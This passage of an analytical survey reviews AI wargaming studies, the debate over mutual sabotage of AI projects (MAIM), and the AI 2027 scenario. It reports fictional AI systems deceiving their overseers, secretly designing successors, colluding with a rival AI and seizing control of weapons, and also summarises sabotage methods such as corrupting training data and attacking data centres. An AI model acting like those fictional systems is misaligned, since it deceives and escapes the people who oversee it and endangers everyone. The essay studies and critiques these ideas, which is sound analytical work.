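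In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions.

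GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it always used them and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one safety test may not be restrained in another. That seems right, although each deadline was tied to a particular crisis, so differences between the crises may explain part of the change.

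Payne also argues that the models lack the taboo that has kept humans from using nuclear weapons since 1945. But the study compares models in a game with leaders in real crises. Every game produced a winner, which rewards risk-taking, and people also take more risks in games. A fair comparison would have people play the same 21 games.

Some of the reasoning that Payne treats as evidence came from the prompt. The study tests power transition theory, which predicts that war is more likely when a rising state is overtaking a declining one. Payne counts the models' talk of a chance that "may not come again" as support for the theory, but one of the quoted passages shows that those words were in the scenario.

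### AI as the opponent

Other organisers use a model to play the enemy of a human team. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a George Mason game of November 2025 in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. These moves split the NATO players over whether to press on or hold back.

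The players and four outside experts on Russia found this mix of legal claims and deniable pressure realistic, but many thought the AI was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took an angry, disproportionate step. This was partly because its prompt included an instruction to weigh each action against a penalty for escalation, and nothing about Vladimir Putin's temperament. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

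In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise on 21 July 2026, members of Congress from both parties played the US government, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. The members came from the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

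The game was set in the summer of 2027. A huge Chinese exercise had in effect quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence had seen preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the US military would need. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets, or attack surfaces. Five were ordinary infrastructure: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The others were stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. A side won a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

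1. The Americans spread their tokens between old infrastructure and AI systems. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while rail and air traffic continued.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and also went after logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, port terminals and the government.
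3. The Americans again defended a broad front. Red Kraken attacked undefended AI logistics software and the data it uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Corrupting that data could lead officials to send supplies to the wrong place while the ports still worked.

CSIS concludes that China could slow an American mobilisation by causing a few days of delay and confusion, without permanent damage. It also presents the game as proof that an agent can imitate Beijing well. The rules offer a simpler explanation for the agent's moves. If each side had 20 tokens to spread over ten surfaces, a defender who put two on each would lose four surfaces to an attacker who put five on each of those four. Any competent opponent would learn to concentrate its attacks and look for gaps, whether or not it knew anything about China. The attacks resembled real Chinese operations, but CSIS had trained the agent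 on such operations.

The finding about logistics is more convincing because it depends less on how closely the agent resembles Beijing. Any capable attacker could exploit weak defences at a company that schedules military cargo. CSIS wants Congress to fund more games of this kind and to test draft laws against an AI opponent, in cooperation with think tanks such as itself.

### Why the results conflict

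| Game | The AI decides for | What shaped its choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries | Rival national goals and a menu with nuclear attack | Arms build-ups and occasional nuclear use |
| Lamparth and colleagues | American advisers | A menu of 21 actions and simulated discussion | Milder or harsher than experts, depending on the setup |
| Jaffer and Jones | American advisers | Generic roles and freely written advice | More cautious than the human council |
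| Payne | Both nuclear powers | A winner in every game, and deadlines in 12 of 21 | Tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games |
| Wolfe | Russia | A penalty for escalation | Pressure short of war |
| CSIS | China | Tokens for cyberattacks only | Attacks on weakly defended targets |

Much of the disagreement between these games comes from what the organisers asked for and allowed. Wolfe's prompt penalised escalation, and the AI kept its pressure below open war. Payne's models had to outlast or defeat an opponent, and their escalation ladder included many nuclear options. GPT-4 at George Mason wrote its own recommendations, so it did not have to consider a missile strike. Red Kraken could not start a shooting war because the game had no such move.

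The choice of model also matters. GPT-4 was fairly consistently restrained. It used almost no violence in Rivera's simulations, made milder choices than the experts when it answered Lamparth's game directly, and was cautious in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-5.2 was also restrained until it had a deadline. Payne suspects that this restraint comes from training models to avoid harmful answers, but cannot prove it from outside OpenAI.

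Researchers also count violence in different ways. Rivera and colleagues report nuclear actions as a share of all actions, while Payne's main figure is the share of games with any tactical nuclear use. The two sides in Payne's study together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of leading to tactical nuclear use, about 95 percent of games would include it. Payne's models were still far more violent than GPT-3.5, but comparing 0.2 percent of actions with 95 percent of games greatly exaggerates the difference.

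The studies also differ in how many human teams they used for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues could average over 48 teams, but the George Mason game had only one human council. That council may have been unusually hawkish, so the game is not enough to conclude that people are generally more aggressive than GPT-4.

### What models can show about governments

Payne finds that the models reason in terms of credibility and ladders of escalation, as Cold War strategists did. This is weak evidence that governments reason the same way, because the models were trained on a vast body of text that includes the strategists' own books and may only be reproducing those books' theories.

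Language models are also poor stand-ins for particular leaders. A model that chooses the same policy whether it is playing a pacifist or a sociopath cannot show how a change of president would affect a crisis. Wolfe's experts noticed a similar problem in the simulated Russia, where the state carried out orders smoothly, with no rivalries, corruption or shortages.

The human players in these studies reveal more about officials than the models do. The experts in Lamparth's game did not significantly change their advice when the AI weapon was less accurate or its crew badly trained, although they did respond to China's posture. This is worrying if real advisers behave the same way, and it would have been hard to discover without human players. Researchers could sensibly use models to run many variations cheaply, find the conditions that seem to matter, such as Payne's deadlines, and then test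 those conditions on human players.

The behavior of models becomes more direct evidence of how governments would act if governments start to follow the models' advice. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials with too much information to absorb may approve an AI's recommendations with little thought, which would leave the AI in charge in practice. To learn how its own system would behave in a crisis, a ministry would have to test that exact model with the prompts and options its officials would use, because changing any of these has changed the results.

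## The argument from mutual sabotage of AI projects, 2024–2026

In several of the games and stories, the side losing the AI race attacks before the leader can finish. Starting in 2024, writers, most of them addressing the U.S. government, debated whether real governments would do the same and whether fear of such an attack could keep the peace. Their essays and strategy papers have no plot, so readers can examine each assumption directly.

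### A government project with a healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects AGI by about 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence, so he expects the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, much as it ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb.

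His argument depends on how far ahead that project would be. He believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, greater than the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. China could still catch up by building data centres and stealing American work, and he warned that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. His worst case is the theft of the weights of an AI that can do AI research, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion. If the two countries were level, neither could stop to check that its systems were safe without falling behind, but a government with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment.

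A long American lead would frighten China more than a short one. Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. But China would have the most reason to attack then, before the advantage became permanent, and it couldn't be sure the democracies would keep the deal once they were far stronger. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

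The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, states that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. If so, a national project would start with the leaks Aschenbrenner feared.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) compared the essay's predictions with events. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones had not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. Some deadlines run to 2028 or later, so a government project may still appear.

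### The premises of MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it assumes that China would sit still while the United States built something that could dominate or destroy it. They expect a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance provokes its rivals to sabotage the project. The argument has five premises:

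1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival. If the rival controls the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. Other states can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it cheaply, compared with what it costs to build.
4. They will do so, because waiting is worse.
5. Every government knows all this, so none dares to try.

The first four premises only predict attacks. Peace depends on governments knowing in advance that the attacks would come.

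The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, David Abecassis recalls a 2023 article by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. Yudkowsky wanted countries in the moratorium to be ready to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". He proposed using force to uphold an agreement, whereas the simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty.

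Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of sabotage, where starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. A state begins with espionage to learn what to hit. It may then turn to covert sabotage, in which an insider or hacker corrupts training data or model weights so that an expensive training run produces a poor model. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, followed by kinetic strikes, such as missile or drone attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. At the top, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

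They also propose several measures to keep the standoff stable:

- Governments should make the ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war.
- States should develop better cyberattacks, so that they do not need missiles.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos.
- States should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats might not deter.
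- States should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI.

Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in a strike. It would also make a strike easier to order, which strengthens the threat but makes a mistaken attack more likely.

### Whether one side could win outright

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead to threaten the others' survival. The United States and China are probably only months apart, and a country that falls behind could stay close by stealing model weights. On this view, the theft that Aschenbrenner fears most would make a monopoly less likely.

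Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a broader objection early in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He predicted that superintelligence would come through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Many advantages would take years to matter, because scientific discoveries still need testing and factories still have to make the products. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will on the rest.

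Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could suddenly become a huge one. Their argument relies on "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have both written about AI speeding up AI research, and say that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

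The companies' plans show what they intend to do, but not whether it will work. Still, participants in the Ottawa workshop pointed out that governments may act on the premise even if it is false, and Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He reports that neither government seems to expect such a moment so far, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model.

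### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM assumes. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, warns that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack.

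An example with invented numbers shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a government watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. Its analysts recognise a real bid 90 percent of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 10 percent of the time. On average, they will raise 1.9 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

Better spying would help only up to a point. Even if Chinese spies have penetrated every American lab, they can learn only what the researchers know, and researchers are often surprised by what their models can do. Abecassis notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A finished model can also improve considerably when its developers train it further or connect it to new tools.

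Deterrence also needs a red line, a threshold that triggers a response. Hendrycks and colleagues draw it at intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks has described as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Abecassis thinks this is the last point at which anyone could react. The recursion might take only days or weeks, and companies could approach it gradually, handing AI a little more of the research each month without taking any step big enough to justify an attack. He also points out that a model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, so a rival could cross the line without intending to.

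Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years, which leaves time to disrupt it. They add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They concede that "AGI" would mean too little as a threshold to influence anyone.

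The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, while the automation of research happens gradually inside a company. A government cannot easily avoid crossing a line if neither it nor its rival can tell where the line is.

Hendrycks and Khoja's claims about the size of a possible lead are also in tension with their claims about the time available to respond. Recursion has to be fast enough to leave behind a rival only months away, but slow enough for that rival to notice and stop it. For example, China might be six months behind and need three months to detect an American recursion, decide what to do and attack. If the recursion takes one month, the attack comes too late. If it takes two years, China can start its own long before the American one finishes, and the case for a desperate attack weakens. In this example, MAIM fits best if the recursion takes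 between three months and a little over six. The range would be wider if early gains were large enough to settle the contest, but still wouldn't cover every recursion lasting "months to years".

Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, and under the strategy states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect pressure and cooperation to grow together, with checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres gradually replacing espionage. The strategy is not entirely circular, since states can start with what they can already see, such as the size of a data centre. But they would then be drawing the red line at an amount of compute, well short of recursion.

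### Whether sabotage works, and for how long

Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced work needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow the project.

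Critics doubt that the damage from sabotage would last. According to Abecassis, developers monitor training closely enough to notice interference and can restore the last good version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread among organisations and differs in design, and operators can stop an attack by switching off the power. Mazarr, repeating the RAND commentary, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

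This disagreement is partly about what the attacker needs to hit. Training a very large model usually requires a huge number of chips working closely together, so one well-aimed attack could stop it. A recursion would also depend on many copies of a finished model doing research. These could run in many data centres, and copies of the weights would survive the loss of any one building. Sabotage would therefore work best before an AI capable of doing the research exists, and least well after the start of the recursion, which is the threshold set by Hendrycks and colleagues.

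Repeated sabotage might only slow a project. In the Hot War scenario, an American cyberattack sets China's main AI site back by a month. If an attacker could do that every six months, the project would still make five months of progress in every six. To stop it, the attacker would have to destroy progress as fast as the developers made it.

Abecassis says that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotage each other and keep advancing. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halt AI development in a game. Some of the exercises are based on *AI 2027*, a scenario that itself includes sabotage of a Chinese project. These games are weak evidence, since an umpire or a rule decides how much damage an attack does.

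Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter a state from starting it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well try. Let p be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G what the state would gain from winning the race, and C what it would lose from a failed attempt compared with never trying. The state gains on average from trying if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, so the threat deters it only if p is greater than G/(G + C). If G is nine times C, sabotage must succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter. If the state would lose as much by holding back as by being sabotaged, C is zero and only certain sabotage would deter it.

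Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply only to especially dangerous methods such as recursion. A government that avoids them could keep the rest of its AI industry, so C is greater than zero. This is a good answer if both sides can tell recursion from ordinary research, so the argument again depends on the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway, because that state must spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions.

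Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might give up an attempt that looked worthwhile on average rather than risk losing an enormous investment. But he thinks deterring a determined state would take a stronger threat, such as a threat to attack things other than AI. Sabotage makes the attempt fail, which is deterrence by denial. The stronger threat would be deterrence by punishment, which makes success not worth having and which strategists often consider more likely to escalate.

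### Retaliation and the comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Mazarr argues that MAD held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to do so. He and his RAND colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each power watches the other with near-paranoia.

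Wildeford and Delaney likewise object that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, including reliable retaliation and the ability to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two are different, but say MAIM is a form of pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it does not depend on retaliation because rivals attack a project as soon as it threatens them, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the attacker can't be identified.

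This explains why the saboteur does not need a retaliatory force, but not why the victim would refrain from retaliating with its own. Iran has no nuclear weapons to use in response to an American attack, whereas the United States and China are both nuclear powers. Iranian strikes have since shown that data centres can become targets in war, but they do not show how a nuclear power would respond to losing the main data centre of its AI programme.

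The claim about identifying attackers also conflicts with another part of the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early attacks can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival must know who attacked and why to understand the warning. Covert sabotage that looks like an ordinary training failure would slow the rival's project without warning it.

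The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack, so a government expecting sabotage has a reason to hurry and hide its work. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence carries such dangers. They argue that fear of surprise would push rational states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

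Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands would readily spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them. Such preparation makes sabotage more likely but does not strengthen deterrence, because a plan known only to a few officials cannot deter a foreign leader.

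### Description, forecast or recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues, the proponents of MAIM, write that it "already describes the strategic picture" that AI superpowers face. They also predict that states will disable threatening projects, and they recommend measures to make the standoff stable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has promoted these measures with a call for policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

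Each version needs different evidence. If MAIM describes the present, it should already affect what governments do. Abecassis asks why the United States and China do not yet threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, apart from American export controls. Supporters could answer that no project has come close enough to the point that would trigger sabotage, or that covert sabotage has stayed secret. Either answer is possible, but the first makes MAIM a claim about the future and the second makes it hard to check.

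The argument is a conditional forecast with no date, so the absence of attacks does not refute it. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney makes it easier to test by restating it as three claims that lead to two conclusions. The first claim is about what China will expect to happen to it. Evidence of Chinese officials' beliefs bears on that claim now, before anyone builds superintelligence. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see a gradual contest, which counts against the claim for now, though their view could change quickly after an American breakthrough.

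As a recommendation, MAIM has to be better than the alternatives. The reply that critics are really complaining about races in general defends MAIM as a description of a dangerous situation. It doesn't defend a policy of issuing threats, because threats could make the situation more dangerous. A government can also accept the forecast without adopting the policy. An official who expects China to sabotage an American project might cancel the project, protect it or negotiate.

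Critics have proposed alternatives. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, which are easier to monitor and stop, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Scher, Abecassis and others at MIRI have since drafted a treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. An earlier red line removes the problem of spotting a recursion at the last minute, but the two governments would have to agree long before the danger was obvious.

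Two RAND proposals focus on living with the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would have the United States try to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. It calls for making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium combines mutual formal promises not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for society against AI-related threats. Mueller and Mazarr also wrote the 2025 RAND commentary with Rehman, so these two proposals are not independent assessments of MAIM.

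The RAND approach conflicts most directly with MAIM over protection. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no rival could disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and would treat such protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as proof of belligerence. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing followed MAIM's logic, Chinese officials could take the new defences as a sign of an imminent American bid for dominance. The promise of restraint in Mazarr's proposal is meant to prevent this, but he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

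## AI 2027, a month-by-month race with two endings, April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which the United States and China do much of what the theorists of sabotage expect. China steals an American AI model, the United States launches cyberattacks on the Chinese project, and each government considers using force. The story begins in mid-2025 and splits in October 2027 into two endings, neither of which includes open war between them. In one, the two countries' AI systems strike a secret deal and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they strike a different one, and the Chinese government falls.

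### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published the story "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on safety at OpenAI. His co-authors were the blogger Scott Alexander, the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

They started from the present day, wrote the first few months, and kept working out what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times until they had a story they found plausible. They also interviewed experts, extrapolated trends and ran tabletop exercises.

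They say they wrote the first ending, in which AI kills almost everyone, without aiming for any particular outcome. For the second, they went back to October 2027 and looked for the most likely path on which people stay in control of AI. They found this harder because the situation in the story was already bad by then. The hopeful ending is therefore their best guess at how things could go well, not a forecast of what will happen.

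Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* describe it as a lower-effort exercise that correctly foresaw the rise of chatbots, models that reason step by step in writing, the gains from using more compute to answer a question, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Four of these five successes concern technology or its cost, so they are a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on AI progress but show little about how well he can predict the behaviour of a frightened government. The list also leaves out whatever he got wrong.

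The year in the title is roughly the one the authors thought most likely for the arrival of AGI. Their median estimate was somewhat later, since 2027 can be the most likely single year even if AGI will probably arrive after it. Other forecasters have disputed the model behind the dates.

### A theft, a failed reprisal and a vote

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Its models, numbered from Agent-0 to Agent-5, take over more and more of its research. China's leading company is DeepCent, also fictional.

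In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The General Secretary distrusts software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually join a group led by DeepCent, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips.

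Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They may succeed only once, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. Party leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to steal.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they mostly extended existing trends. In 2027 AI starts to accelerate AI research, which is harder to predict. Within that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. They call this pace roughly their median guess but think it could be up to five times faster or slower, so the change might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Five years would give a government time to negotiate a treaty and prepare an invasion, but it could hardly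 do either in ten weeks.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking abilities. China then steals the model, using an insider's administrator access to copy the weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic raises the alarm, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. By now 40 percent of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

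In May the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent, but disagree about what it will mean. They concentrate on security. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must obtain a clearance within two months, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and staff who sympathise with AI safety and might talk to the press. One spy remains. Britain learns nothing about the new model, Agent-3, because OpenBrain had promised to share models only before their public release.

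By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In July the company releases a smaller version of Agent-3. Outside testers find that the model, if given some extra training, can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

The mood in Washington in August is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. Defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House tightens chip exports and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3, to win goodwill in case of a conflict. Officials prepare further plans:

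- If America's lead is in danger, the government could take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10.
- As a last resort, the Pentagon is to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centres.
- A small group considers what to do if an AI escapes and allies itself with a foreign enemy. Officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.
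- Diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty for AI, but the administration prefers to increase America's lead.

Beijing reaches many of the same conclusions from a weaker position. DeepCent is two months behind, and its AI speeds up research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. The doves want to try again to steal the weights, perhaps by breaking into an American data centre. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms-control treaty, without success.

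In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving and working against them. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to run the project with OpenBrain.

The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. It could protect the American lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably require kinetic strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to the committee members. The story splits at their vote, which is 6–4 for continuing in one branch and 6–4 for slowing down in the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing past this point to predicting the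 moves of a much better chess player, since the AI systems in the story are now more capable than the best humans in most fields. They say they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that advanced AI could soon let the United States overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that AI systems may not be under control. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President not to stop while America is winning.

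In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, realises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building drones, advanced hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Chinese AI systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. The generals, who had been reluctant to take humans out of the loop, give the AI control of weapons.

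Both governments open special economic zones, where AI directs the building of factories without the usual regulations. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues list weapons such a build-up could produce, including a fleet of undersea drones that would follow the enemy's nuclear submarines, ready to destroy them all at once, and a swarm of small drones that a few spies could smuggle in and launch at data centres and military bases. By 2029 there are insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and nuclear missiles that are harder to intercept.

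The two countries then agree to end the arms race. On the advice of their AI systems, they replace both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch each country replace its chips. The treaty is a sham, because Consensus-1 serves the two AI systems that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons and hunts down survivors with drones. In this ending, the main effect of the generals' fear of war is to persuade them to arm the AI.

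### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in plain English so that people can check it. From Safer-3 onwards, people can no longer read the new models' reasoning, and earlier models check them instead. OpenBrain loses its lead by switching to Safer-1. To regain it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him power over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute.

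By December 2027 the two countries' models are about equal, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. It was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merger of the two projects and an international regulator. Both governments have worked on ways to verify an agreement, such as inspections of switched-off chips and tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. But neither government fully trusts the devices or wants to be seen giving in, so they reach no agreement.

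American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese project by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent by February 2028. China also attacks OpenBrain, with less effect. The sabotage constantly slows both projects without deterring either side or starting a war.

In February Safer-3 offers the President three strategies. He can do nothing and let China overtake him, race until he can crush China, or compromise. Safer-3 warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race. He hopes that China will not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures". By May both countries are building robot armies.

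At a summit in June the Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do run tests designed by Safer-4, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at China's data centres, and the talks stall.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China and offers a deal. The two AI systems divide the resources of outer space roughly according to power, with most going to Safer-4. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Both countries sign a public peace treaty, which conceals the private deal, and start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 has told the White House everything,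 but DeepCent-2 has told Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China, AI systems sabotage the attempt to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government under obvious American control.

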